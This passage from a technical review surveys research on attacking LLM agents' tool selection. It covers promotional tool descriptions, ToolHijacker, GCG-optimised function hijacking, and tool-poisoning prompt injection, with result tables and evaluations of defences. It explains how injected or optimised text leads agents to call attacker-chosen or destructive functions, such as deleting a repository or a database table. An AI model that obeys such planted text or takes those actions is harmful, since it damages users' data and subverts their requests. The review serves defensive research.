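The published version extends the comparison to 17 models. On their conference poster, the researchers report that larger models and reasoning models remained vulnerable, and that claiming a tool was actively maintained worked especially well on proprietary models. These tests all use two equally good tools, so they don't show how often an assertive description would make a model choose a worse one.

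### Letting a model write the advertisement

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford and Microsoft automated the search for wording that makes agents more likely to choose a tool. Their attacker is a legitimate publisher in a tool marketplace who can change a tool's name and description but not its parameters. The attacker sees the competing tools, a sample of users' requests and statistics on how often agents choose each tool, but may not know which model the agents run.

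The attacker looks for the tool text $t$ that maximises

$$\sum_{q \in Q} P(\text{call to } t \mid \text{system prompt},\; T \cup \{t\},\; q)$$

where $Q$ is the set of requests and $T$ the set of competing tools. The search works much like the A/B testing of an advertisement:

1. The target model answers 100 requests, choosing among five tools that can all do the job.
2. The attacker counts how often it chose the promoted tool.
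3. The attacker's language model, which in the main tests is the same model as the target, reads the earlier attempts and their scores, then writes a new name and description.
4. After ten rounds, the attacker keeps the version with the highest score.

The tasks came from ToolBench and covered ten common needs, such as weather forecasts, address lookup and language detection. Sneh and colleagues shuffled the order of the tools, so each should get about 20% of the calls. They compared ToolTweak with a fixed block of promotional text based on the edits from Faghih and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of requests that went to the promoted tool. The last three columns show the results with a defence in which the target model first rewrites every description in neutral language.

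| Target model | No attack | ToolTweak | Fixed text | ToolTweak, rewritten | ToolTweak, tuned against rewriting | Fixed text, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1 | 81.6 | 68.6 | 48.6 | 59.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8 | 48.6 | 56.1 | 30.1 | 37.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.9 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.4 | 32.7 | 44.8 | 22.7 |
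| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 33.9 | 38.1 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.2 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 32.7 |

With no defence, the fixed text beat ToolTweak on five of the six models, even though the comparison favoured ToolTweak. ToolTweak's score was the best of ten rounds, chosen on the same requests used for scoring, while the fixed text had one attempt. A publisher facing an undefended agent would therefore usually do better to copy a known boast than to search for new wording.

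Most of the gain from searching came with the first rewrite. Later rounds added at most 20 points for DeepSeek and less for the others. When the attacker saw only the usage statistics, without the requests or the competing tools, about 60% of DeepSeek's calls still went to the promoted tool.

Descriptions tuned on one model often worked on another, but the model choosing the tool mattered more than the model that wrote the description. DeepSeek chose the promoted tool about 60% of the time, whichever model had written its description. Gemini and Llama typically chose it 20–40% of the time, where 20% is chance.

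A tool's name can also affect whether a model selects it. In a separate test on BFCL tasks, Sneh and colleagues offered two tools that were identical except that one name ended in 1 and the other in 2. Averaged over both orders, Qwen2.5-7B chose number 1 in 72.6% of cases and Llama3.2-3B in 65.6%. The researchers suggest the number reads like a ranking. When Gemini, acting as the attacker, failed to raise its tool's share of selections, it copied a popular competitor's name. The API rejected the duplicate, but software that accepts duplicate names would face the same-name problem that AgentRobustBench tests.

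### Rewriting the descriptions

The rewriting defence removes most of the benefit of the fixed text. Averaged over the six models, the fixed text's share of calls fell from 65% to 27%. ToolTweak's share fell from 56% to 39%, but rose to 49% when the attacker tuned the text against an agent that used the defence. ToolTweak's search is therefore most useful to an attacker who expects the agent to use a defence.

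Rewriting tool descriptions in neutral language can leave bias in place, partly because Sneh and colleagues told the attacking model to build its bias into factual-sounding claims that an editor would hesitate to delete. A boast is easy to remove, but a statement about coverage or response time may be information the agent needs, and the model doing the rewriting can't check whether it is true. The defence also leaves names unchanged, so a tool whose name includes a claim to be the best keeps that advantage however neutral its description becomes. An obvious next test would be to replace the names with neutral ones.

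The researchers judged the defence partly by whether it brought the five tools' shares closer to equal. Shares became more equal for 88% of the tools they tested on DeepSeek and 60% on Qwen, but only 42% on Llama. Equal shares are a reasonable goal in this experiment because the tools were supposed to be interchangeable. In a real marketplace, one weather service may be more accurate than another, and a good agent should prefer the more accurate one.

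Sneh and colleagues also tried to detect the promotional descriptions by their perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Detectors often flag high-perplexity text because some automated attacks produce gibberish. ToolTweak's descriptions are fluent, and on average they had lower perplexity than the originals, but the two groups overlapped too much for a simple threshold to separate them. ToolTweak's descriptions were also much longer, and combining length with perplexity separated the groups fairly well. However, such a filter could also flag thorough descriptions with examples written by honest publishers.

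### Getting past the search step

In all these tests, the promoted tool was already in front of the model. An agent with hundreds of tools usually can't show them all, so a program called a retriever first compares the request with every tool's text and passes on the closest matches. An attacker then has to succeed twice:

$$P(\text{selected}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{selected} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

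Retrieval and selection favor different descriptions. A retriever ranks tools by similarity to the request, so a long advertisement may lower a tool's rank by diluting the words that match. When the model then selects a tool, the description may need to show why this one is preferable to nine other relevant ones.

ToolHijacker, which Shi, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025), splits the malicious tool's description into one part for the retriever and another for the model. The attacker chooses a target task but doesn't see users' actual requests, the other tools, the retriever or the model. The attacker therefore writes sample requests and optimises the text on a stand-in retriever and model, hoping it will also work on the real ones.

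ToolHijacker uses prompt injection, unlike the edits from Faghih and colleagues. In the ContextLeak experiments, it often led models to select the attacker's tool. Shi and colleagues tested StruQ, SecAlign and several detectors as defenses against it and found them all insufficient.

ToolCommander (2024) was an earlier attack on the same two steps. It planted tools that collected users' requests, then used those requests to improve the planted tools. ToolHijacker does not use real requests. The MCP preference manipulation attack (2025) is closer to ordinary advertising. It put promotional wording in the names and descriptions of a server's tools, and a second version used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate texts, to make the promotion less obvious.

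### Ten correct choices in a row

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) estimates how often an agent chooses correctly when new misleading tools keep arriving, whereas an attack's success rate describes one set of malicious tools. The inserted tools have a name, a description and parameters, but no working code.

The main test uses 300 BFCL tools. Each trial starts with a user's request and goes through up to ten rounds:

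1. A small language model, Gemma-3 4B, writes five misleading tools for the request. For some tests, a program then copies a real tool's parameters, swaps letters for lookalikes from another alphabet, or adds a label such as a version number or an official-looking endorsement.
2. The retriever searches the original tools and the five new ones, and passes on the ten closest matches.
3. The agent's model, the selector, chooses one of the ten.
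4. If the choice is unsuitable, the trial ends in failure. Otherwise, five new tools replace the last five, and their writer learns which tool they must beat.

A trial succeeds only if every choice is suitable. With $J_r = 1$ for a suitable choice in round $r$ and 0 for any other, the result of a trial is

$$Z = J_1 \times J_2 \times \dots \times J_{10}$$

This makes each trial a success or a failure, so Yeon and colleagues use the standard Clopper–Pearson method to calculate how high the true success rate could plausibly be.

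Suppose the calendar assistant passes 2 trials out of 10. Its true success rate $p$ could be well above 20%, because ten trials are few. The method finds the value of $p$ at which two or fewer successes would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{10} + 10p(1-p)^9 + 45p^2(1-p)^8 = 0.05$$

The three terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two successes. The solution is about 0.51, so the 95% upper bound is 51%. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the general equation is

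$$\sum_{j=0}^{s} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

With Llama-3.1-8B as the selector, about 180 of 1,000 trials (18%) succeeded when the inserted tools were designed to look more appealing than the real one. This is close to the 20% in the small example, but the larger number of trials lowers the upper bound on the success rate to 0.20.

### The bounds

Yeon and colleagues tested four open models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 14B). The models chose a suitable tool 71–77% of the time when no tools were inserted. The upper bound on this rate fell to about 20% for all four in the two hardest tests, where one added more appealing tools and the other crowded the list with near-copies.

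The next table shows Llama-3.1-8B's bounds after ten rounds, without a defence and with each of five defences.

| What the inserted tools do | No defence | Duplicate removal | Phrase monitor | StruQ | SecAlign | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look more appealing | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Crowd the list with near-copies | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
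| Ask for administrator rights | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Make the model refuse | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Offer a related but different service | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The model mostly recognised tools for a related but different purpose. It had far more trouble with tools that looked more appealing, and the added labels account for part of that. Turning off the program that copies parameters and adds labels raised the bound for appealing tools from 0.20 to 0.33.

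Removing duplicates more than doubled the bound for near-copies but hardly changed it for appealing tools. The perplexity filter also worked much better against near-copies, probably because the program swaps letters for lookalikes only in that test, and the swaps make the text unusual. The appealing tools have ordinary, fluent descriptions, like ToolTweak's.

The writer of the misleading tools learns which tool the model chose in the previous round, and Yeon and colleagues attribute most of the drop to this feedback. Their comparison supports that only for the milder tests. The bound was 0.81 with no inserted tools. For administrator rights, it was 0.79 without feedback and 0.65 with it, so nearly all of that drop depends on feedback. For near-copies, the bound fell to 0.24 even without feedback, compared with 0.20 with it, and for appealing tools it fell to 0.37 without feedback.

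### What an upper bound can't promise

These certificates give a maximum for how often an agent chooses correctly, while engineers usually want a minimum, such as "this agent chooses correctly at least 95% of the time." A bound of 0.20 is strong evidence that an agent does badly under the test conditions, but a bound of 0.95 wouldn't show that it does well. Running fewer trials also raises the bound, as the example with ten trials shows, so two agents' bounds are comparable only if both had about the same number of trials.

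The bound also covers ten choices, whereas the models' 71–77% accuracy without inserted tools is for a single choice. An agent with an independent 90% chance of choosing correctly each time would pass all ten rounds 35% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B and the appealing tools, the bound was 0.50 after one round, 0.30 after five and 0.20 after ten. Most of the failures therefore came in the first round, and agents that passed it had roughly a 90% chance of passing each later one. Requiring ten correct choices makes sense if one mistake could expose private data or delete a file. For a weather lookup, the single-round figure is more useful. A better baseline for the ten-round figure would be ten rounds with new but harmless tools.

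The 95% confidence also applies only to these requests, this retriever and the kinds of tools that Gemma-3 4B writes under these prompts. A more skilled attacker could lower the success rate, and a marketplace where few publishers cheat would be much safer. The bound relies on a language model to judge whether each choice was suitable. That model agreed with people on 93% of 200 audited outcomes, and Yeon and colleagues calculate that correcting its false passes would change the two lowest bounds by at most 0.05.

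The model can't always avoid a wrong choice in these tests. Some near-copies have the real tool's description and parameters and a name that looks the same. They fail because no code implements them, which the model can't detect. The low score for near-copies is therefore better evidence of the risk of letting anyone publish a tool than of how well the model reads tool descriptions.

### Showing the model fewer tools

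One response is to shorten the list of tools before the model sees it. A retriever already does this, but it can leave out the right tool. With no inserted tools, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 77% of the time with the ordinary retriever and 95% of the time when Yeon and colleagues made sure the list included a suitable tool. The retriever therefore caused most of these failures.

Near-copies pushed the suitable tool off the list in 21% of trials after one round and in 89% by the tenth. Yet about 18% of trials succeeded, more than the remaining 11%. Since success requires a suitable tool on the list in every round, another acceptable tool must sometimes have replaced the original.

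Guaranteeing a suitable tool a place on the list raised the ten-round bound for appealing tools from 0.20 to 0.43, a larger gain than any of the five defences achieved in that test. Even so, the model still usually chose a misleading tool at some point, although a working one was on the list. The guarantee also relied on the benchmark's answer key, which identifies the right tool. A company could approximate it by approving a small set of tools by hand, but an automatic filter has to judge relevance from the same names and descriptions that the attacker writes.

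In *BiasBusters* (2026), Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues found that when several tools did the same job, seven models either kept choosing one provider or favoured tools near the top of the list. They propose a different kind of filter, which narrows the list to the relevant tools and then picks one at random, so the model doesn't make the final choice. This greatly reduced the bias while still covering most tasks.

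Random choice removes the reward for persuasive wording but encourages publishers to submit copies. If five equivalent tools share the requests equally, each gets 20%. A publisher who adds four copies of its own tool then owns five of the nine and gets 56%. To prevent this, the filter would have to recognise the copies as one product, which is harder once a language model has given each a different name and description. Random choice also gives a bad tool as many calls as a good one if the bad tool's description makes it look relevant.

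Faghih and colleagues argue that reading descriptions carefully will never be enough, because nothing guarantees that a description matches what the tool does. They propose giving models a record of each tool's past behaviour, collected from other agents and maintained by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. Such a record would help most with tools that have been in use for some time. A new tool would have no history, and a publisher could build a good record with an honest tool before changing what it does.

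## Optimised text that forces a chosen function

Belkhiter and colleagues made models call tools that had nothing to do with the request by adding a short string of mostly meaningless text to the tools' descriptions, which they call a function hijacking attack. Promotional descriptions, by contrast, mainly help tools that could do the job anyway, because they work by making a tool look like a good choice. When the researchers optimised the text for a single request, the model called the attacker's tool in 70–100% of tasks. Text optimised on one model worked on another only 11–28% of the time.

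In one demonstration, a user asked for a new private GitHub repository and Llama-3.2-3B called `delete_repository`. The researchers had added that tool because the original server doesn't offer it.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker runs or has compromised an MCP server and can edit one tool's description, but can't see or change the user's request. Belkhiter and colleagues chose the description because only the model uses it, whereas changing a tool's name or parameters could break the application's code.

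The attacker also needs a copy of the model, because the search for the text uses the model's gradients, which estimate how the output would change if each input token changed. The search uses these estimates to find promising replacement tokens, tests some of them and keeps the best. This method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from jailbreaking research by Zou and colleagues (2023), who used it to make chatbots answer harmful requests.

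### Why the name is enough

Let $x$ be the whole input, including the altered description, and let $y$ be the start of a call to the attacker's function, up to the end of its name. The search tries to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x) = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives this opening a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6. At 90%, it is about 0.1.

The loss does not include the arguments, because a model that has started a call will usually finish it. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The added text makes the model start a call to `country_info.largest_city`, and the model then fills in "Brazil" on its own.

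The name also stays the same when the arguments change, so the attacker can optimise one text for $n$ requests by adding up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{univ}} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x^{(j)})$$

Each $x^{(j)}$ contains the same added text but a different request. The logarithm makes the total loss large if the target is very unlikely on even one request. Suppose one text gives the target a probability of 99% on one request and 1% on another, while a second text gives it 50% on both. The average probability is the same, but the total losses are about 4.6 and 1.4, so the search selects the second text.

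Qwen3 models normally reason before they write a call. For these models, the target also includes an empty reasoning section, which is how their output begins when a developer turns reasoning off. A successful text therefore makes the model skip its reasoning and choose the wrong function.

### Results on single requests

Belkhiter and colleagues tested five models on the 200 BFCL "multiple" tasks. They compared hijacking with the simple injection attack, in which a larger model (here Llama-3-70B) writes an extra function for each request. The table shows percentages, with reasoning off for Qwen3. A "valid" call also has the required number and types of arguments.

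| Model | Right function, no attack | Hijacking: name | Hijacking: valid | Injected function: name | Injected function: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88 | 97 | 88 | 80 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 99 | 92 | 79 | 56 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96 | 100 | 92 | 91 | 58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97 | 70 | 65 | 86 | 55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98 | 82 | 73 | 91 | 57 |

Injection got more calls than hijacking on the two largest models, though fewer of them were valid. The injected function is described as doing exactly what the user wants, so calling it is a sensible choice, whereas the hijacked function usually does something else. The preference manipulation attack, which relies on promotional wording, never got more than 10% here.

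The researchers attribute the attack's lower success on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B to the added difficulty of suppressing the models' reasoning. But the attack also had to suppress reasoning in Qwen3-1.7B, where it succeeded every time, so model size probably matters too.

In this test, the attacker optimises a separate text for each request, so must know the request in advance. This contradicts the attack's assumptions, and Belkhiter and colleagues treat the results as a diagnostic rather than a realistic attack.

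### Length, position and other tools

In further tests on Llama-3.2-3B, an optimised text of 60 tokens, about 5% of the input on average, hijacked nearly every task. With 10 tokens, about 1.5% of the input, success fell to 65%. In ordinary jailbreaks, the optimised text makes up 25–50% of the prompt. The researchers suspect that the text has less influence when it makes up a smaller share of the input. However, a shorter text also gives the search fewer tokens to change, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

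The search needed fewer steps when the target function came first in the list and more when the list contained extra functions. A publisher can order the tools on its own server but probably can't control where an application lists them relative to other servers' tools.

Functions that a developer adds later can also disrupt the attack. On one BFCL task, the text usually still worked with up to about three irrelevant functions added, but became unreliable with five or more. Optimising it over lists of two to five functions raised success above 85%, even with 25 added functions. But the researchers picked this task partly because the attack succeeded on it quickly, so other tasks may be harder.

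They describe the attack as largely independent of what the functions do. This is mostly right, but Llama-3.2-3B was slightly easier to hijack when the target function was closer in meaning to the request. For function names, the correlation between similarity and the number of steps was −0.20, so similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation.

### How new were the held-out requests?

For a more realistic test, Belkhiter and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to generate two sets of requests from each BFCL task. The first set needed the same function with different arguments, and the second rephrased the original request. The team optimised the text on the first set and tested it on the second.

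For the calendar assistant, an attacker might optimise the text on requests to move a dentist's appointment or a team lunch, then test it on "Shift my budget review to 3 pm on Friday 12 June." The test request is new, but it has the same correct function and the same list of tools as the requests used for optimisation. The results therefore don't show that one text can hijack arbitrary requests.

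The next table shows the percentage of the time that models called the attacker's function. In cells with two figures, the first is with reasoning off and the second is with reasoning on.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, requests used for optimisation | 100 | 95.5 / 95.5 | 66.7 / 66.7 |
| Hijacking, held-out requests | 81.9 | 72.7 / 72.7 | 62.5 / 62.5 |
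| Function written from the request, held-out | 86.2 | 82.5 / 67.7 | 79.3 / 72.8 |
| Function written from the request and tool list, held-out | 63.0 | 58.8 / 52.9 | 61.0 / 64.8 |
| Function refined over several rounds, held-out | 61.8 | 70.1 / 81.2 | 57.0 / 64.1 |

The simplest injection attack beat hijacking in four of the five held-out comparisons, but the comparison may favour it. If Llama-3-70B wrote the attack's function from the original request, that function was designed for exactly the task in the rephrased versions. On the requests with different arguments, the same attack scored 31–52%, well below hijacking.

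Injection also takes much less time and money. Refining a function over ten rounds took about 23 minutes per task and cost less than half a cent. Running 1,000 steps to optimise a hijacking text over several requests for Qwen3-8B took about 54 hours on two graphics cards, and the main test used 2,000 steps. An attacker who can publish any tool would usually do better to write one that the model is likely to choose. Hijacking makes more sense for someone who wants the model to call a particular existing function, such as one that deletes files.

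The attacker also has to guess what users will ask for. Texts optimised for one kind of request failed when the user wanted something else from the same tools, although texts optimised for several kinds worked on all of them. This gives the attacker some control over which requests to hijack. A text that hijacks only one kind may be harder to notice because the others still work normally.

These rates apply when the model always picks its most probable next token. Many applications add some randomness to this choice. With a typical amount of randomness, success on the optimisation requests fell from 100% to 94% for Mistral-7B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

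### Valid calls with made-up values

Some of the valid calls contained values that would be useless to an attacker. In the GitHub demonstration, the model generated a call to delete a repository called `mcp_server`, although the user had mentioned only "Hello World". In another, the user asked for a list of Slack channels, and the model posted the message "List available channels" to a channel with the ID `C0123456789`. The user never gave that ID, which looks like a placeholder.

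Both calls would probably fail on a real account, unless a repository or channel with that name or ID exists. A hijacked `create_event` would be more likely to work, since the request already contains a title, date and time. But the loss doesn't reward particular argument values, so an attacker who wants to send money to a specific account would need another method. For held-out requests and for transfer to other models, the researchers report only the function-name rate.

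### Moving the text to another model

Belkhiter and colleagues also tried each text on models they had not optimised it for. The table shows the function-name rate, in percent, on the requests used for optimisation.

| Optimised on | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 95 | 21 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 16 | 67 | 19 |

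Even the lowest figure is too high to be ordinary error, because Mistral-7B chose the right function for 99% of these requests with no attack. Oddly, the texts that worked best on Qwen3-14B came from Mistral-7B rather than from the other Qwen models. The paper's appendix gives 24% instead of 19% for the last cell, which doesn't change the conclusion.

The researchers didn't test any closed models. The nearest evidence comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). They used the same kind of optimiser but put the optimised text in tool outputs, such as calendar entries, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's action. The attack succeeded in 23–24% of trials on Qwen3-4B.

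Hofer and colleagues then tested other models with texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B. The texts' success rate was 25–36% on the larger Qwen3-32B, below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results suggest that hijacking texts from small open models would rarely work on the leading closed ones, although tool descriptions could behave differently from tool outputs.

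Keeping a model's gradients secret may protect it less than expected. When Hofer and colleagues proposed replacement tokens at random instead of using gradients, the attack did at least as well (about 33% compared with 25%). The random search still has to measure how probable each candidate makes the target output, so an attacker would need access to those probabilities.

ToolHijacker's malicious tools transferred much better. Shi and colleagues used a gradient-based version to optimise the tool descriptions on Llama-3-8B. Four closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then selected the malicious tool in 70–93% of trials.

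The likely reason is that ToolHijacker's text still means something. It describes the malicious tool as doing what the user asked, and the search starts from natural sentences and penalises text that becomes hard to read. Such a description can influence any model that understands English, whereas the effect of a meaningless string depends on the quirks of one model. The gradient-free version of ToolHijacker did about as well on the same closed models, at 79–96%, which also suggests that the meaning accounts for most of the effect.

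Research on jailbreaks explains transfer in more detail. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that optimised text transfers better when it pushes the model's internal state further from refusal. This explanation may not apply to tool calling, because a model that calls the wrong calendar tool usually had no reason to refuse.

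### The disagreement with earlier work

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial perturbations had little effect on agents. They altered users' requests in 144 simulated tasks to try to trap the agent in a loop or otherwise stop it from finishing. The table shows the percentage of tasks that failed.

| Change to the request | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
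|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| Text optimised with GCG | 15.5 | 13.2 | 20.0 |
| Paraphrase | 14.2 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Lookalike characters | 15.1 | 10.1 | 8.2 |

Only the optimised text had a noticeable effect, and only on Claude 2, where it caused about 14 more failures. Zhang and colleagues suspected that nonsense in the request confused these agents and that the text's intended target mattered little.

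Belkhiter and colleagues present their results as qualifying this finding, but the two experiments hardly conflict. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the gradients of the models they attacked, so they optimised the text on another model and hoped it would transfer. They also never used it to force a particular function, because they assumed such text could only disrupt an agent.

That assumption was wrong, at least for small open models. Doubts about transfer still seem mostly right for an attacker who has no copy of the model. This attack is therefore a greater concern for developers who deploy open models than for those who use closed ones, because anyone can download an open model and optimise text against it.

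### Filtering the descriptions

Belkhiter and colleagues tested three simple defences that edit tool descriptions before the model reads them. The table shows the attack's function-name rate in percent and each defence's effect on accuracy when there was no attack.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 89 | 53 | – |
| Standardise characters and spacing | 85 | 78 | 44 | Almost none |
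| Remove suspicious symbols | 28 | 6 | 7 | 3 to 9 points lower |
| Cut the description based on its original length | 16 | 4 | 9 | Almost none |

The size of the improvements is slightly uncertain because the figures with no defence are identical to those for the optimisation requests, but the paper labels the table as showing the rephrased requests.

Cutting the description worked best, but the researchers point out that an application normally doesn't know the original length. It could know if the developer had saved a reviewed copy before a compromised server changed the text, but then comparing the two versions would reveal the change without measuring length. Neither method helps if the publisher was malicious from the start.

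None of the three defences measures perplexity, but Shi and colleagues tested perplexity filters on ToolHijacker's gradient-optimised descriptions. A filter that scored each description as a whole missed 13 of 14. One that scored short stretches separately, so that ordinary words couldn't mask a strange phrase, missed 9 of 14. A filter would probably catch more of the hijacking attack's texts, because that attack's search, unlike ToolHijacker's, doesn't penalise high perplexity.

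An attacker could add a similar penalty to the hijacking attack. The attack might then be less effective, since the search would have fewer strings to choose from, but nobody seems to have measured the trade-off. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) describes a newer attack on tool selection that already includes perplexity in its objective.

Perplexity filters can also flag ordinary tools. *A2M* (2026) reports that 44% of ordinary tools had a perplexity above 100, compared with 8–33% of the malicious material in its four attack scenarios, so a filter at that threshold would flag a larger share of the ordinary tools. The attacks use more readable text than GCG produces, much like the fluent descriptions that Sneh and colleagues couldn't separate by perplexity alone.

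Another approach, used in *Snare* (2026), is to train a small set of additional weights so that the search for attack text fails. Text optimised on the original models stopped working on the modified ones, and text optimised on the modified models also failed. The tests used jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the method would stop function hijacking or how it would affect ordinary tool calls.

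## Injected instructions and the defences tested against them

The text for a function hijacking attack can take hours of computing to find, and it usually fails on other models. An attacker can also write an instruction in plain English and put it where the model will read it. In tests by Dolcetti and colleagues, such instructions made Qwen3-8B call a harmful function in up to 95% of tasks. The researchers also tested eight defences, each of which failed against at least one attack or interfered with ordinary use, and often did both.

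### One planted function, three places

The study uses 172 tasks from BFCL's "multiple" set. A language model wrote plausible code for every function, and the tested models could read both this code and the schemas. This access is realistic for a company's in-house tools, but an outside MCP server normally sends only the schema.

The attacker wants the model to call a planted function with a neutral name, whose code tries to delete a database table. The three attacks put their text in different places:

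- **Direct prompt injection:** in the user's message.
- **Simple tool poisoning:** at the end of every tool's description.
- **Renaming tool poisoning:** in every tool's description and in a variable at the start of every tool's code.

The table shows the percentage of correct calls, then the percentage of calls to the planted function.

| Where the text is | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Granite 3.2-8B | Granite 3.3-8B |
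|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92 / 0 | 66 / 0 | 84 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| User's message | 6 / 94 | 20 / 58 | 34 / 56 | 80 / 0 |
| Descriptions | 4 / 95 | 50 / 23 | 72 / 12 | 39 / 51 |
| Descriptions and code | 24 / 74 | 69 / 2 | 84 / 1 | 83 / 0 |

IBM's two Granite models are successive versions, but they have opposite weaknesses. Granite 3.3 ignored injected instructions in the user's message but followed those in tool descriptions about half the time, while Granite 3.2 mostly did the reverse. A developer who tested only injection through the user's message would wrongly conclude that the newer version was safe.

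Only Qwen3-8B was vulnerable to the third attack. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest that this model attends more to the tools' code than the other models do.

Both tool attacks change every description on the list, which a single dishonest publisher could not do. They are closer to what someone could do after breaking into the application or the registry that supplies its tools.

### Results by placement

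*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes a weaker attacker, who runs one malicious server or plants text in data that the agent will look up. The benchmark has about 2,000 attack cases, built from 65 user tasks and 405 malicious tools. The tools really run, and an attack usually counts as successful if it changes the agent's workspace, for example by altering a file or stopping a program.

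Five of the 12 attack types use a single placement, and seven combine two methods. The table shows attack success rates for the five single placements and for all 12 types. The last column shows the percentage of user tasks that the agent completed under attack.

| Model | Tool description | Unneeded parameter | Output posing as the user | Output posing as an error | Retrieved data | All 12 types | Tasks completed |
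|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 46 | 35 | 19 | 0 | 20 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 95 | 92 | 65 | 40 | 59 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52 | 36 | 8 | 19 | 0 | 30 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18 | 93 | 66 | 85 | 75 | 61 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 | 94 | 47 | 66 | 40 | 53 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 99 | 0.3 | 1 | 30 | 37 | 84 |
| Average of ten models | 20 | 77 | 46 | 39 | 20 | 40 | 57 |

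The unneeded parameter attack had the highest average. The malicious tool's schema includes a parameter the tool doesn't need, such as the name of the language model. Models normally fill in the parameters a schema lists, so the attack can work without the model following a suspicious instruction. The harm also depends on what the parameter collects, and a leaked model name is much less serious than a deleted file.

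The models differ greatly in which placement they resist. GPT-4o mini almost never followed instructions in a tool description, but it followed 92% of those disguised as a user message in a tool output. GPT-5 ignored nearly all of the fake user messages but followed about half of the instructions in descriptions. One likely reason is that the benchmark puts tool descriptions in the system prompt, which developers train models to give more authority than tool outputs. The figures for retrieved data are less reliable because they seem to come from only about 20 cases per model, since all of them are multiples of 5%.

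The attacks in tool outputs work only if the agent calls the malicious tool. When a legitimate tool was also available, the fake error message succeeded in 30% of cases if the malicious tool had a promotional description and in 15% if it imitated the legitimate tool's name. When no legitimate tool was available, the message succeeded in 39% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues argue that combined attacks strengthen each other. Instructions in both the description and a fake user message succeeded in 56% of cases, more than either did alone. But an attacker with two chances should do better than one with a single chance anyway. If the two placements worked independently, each model's rate would be

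$$1 - (1 - p_{\text{description}})(1 - p_{\text{output}})$$

This averages about 60% across the ten models, so the combination did no better than two separate attempts would.

Long tasks may weaken simple attacks. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that for most models, the success rate of an ordinary poisoned description fell close to zero over a 20-round task, although the paper's own optimised attack stayed effective for longer.

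### Are more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that are better at completing users' tasks are also easier to attack. Across their ten models, the correlation between tasks completed and attack success is about 0.8. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because these attacks succeed only if the model writes a working tool call. Llama 3.1 8B completed only 34% of the users' tasks, so its low attack success rate may reflect poor tool use more than resistance to the attacks.

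GPT-5 is the clearest exception. It completed 84% of tasks, second only to DeepSeek-V3.1, but had a below-average attack rate. GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, had the second-highest attack rate. A capable model can therefore be fairly resistant, but a model that resists attacks only because it uses tools badly will probably become more vulnerable as its tool use improves.

### Inspecting or rewriting the text

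Six of the eight defences that Dolcetti and colleagues tested act on text before the model writes its call. Three of these change what the model sees:

- **Similarity selection** uses a small embedding model to find the tool closest to the user's request, and shows the main model only that tool.
- **Obfuscation** replaces tool names and the names inside their code, then converts the chosen name back afterwards.
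- **Description rewriting** discards the original descriptions and has another language model write new ones from the code.

The next table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Granite 3.2 and Granite 3.3, in that order. The last three columns show how often each model called the planted function.

| Defence | Correct calls, no attack | Text in message | Text in descriptions | Text in descriptions and code |
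|---|---|---|---|---|
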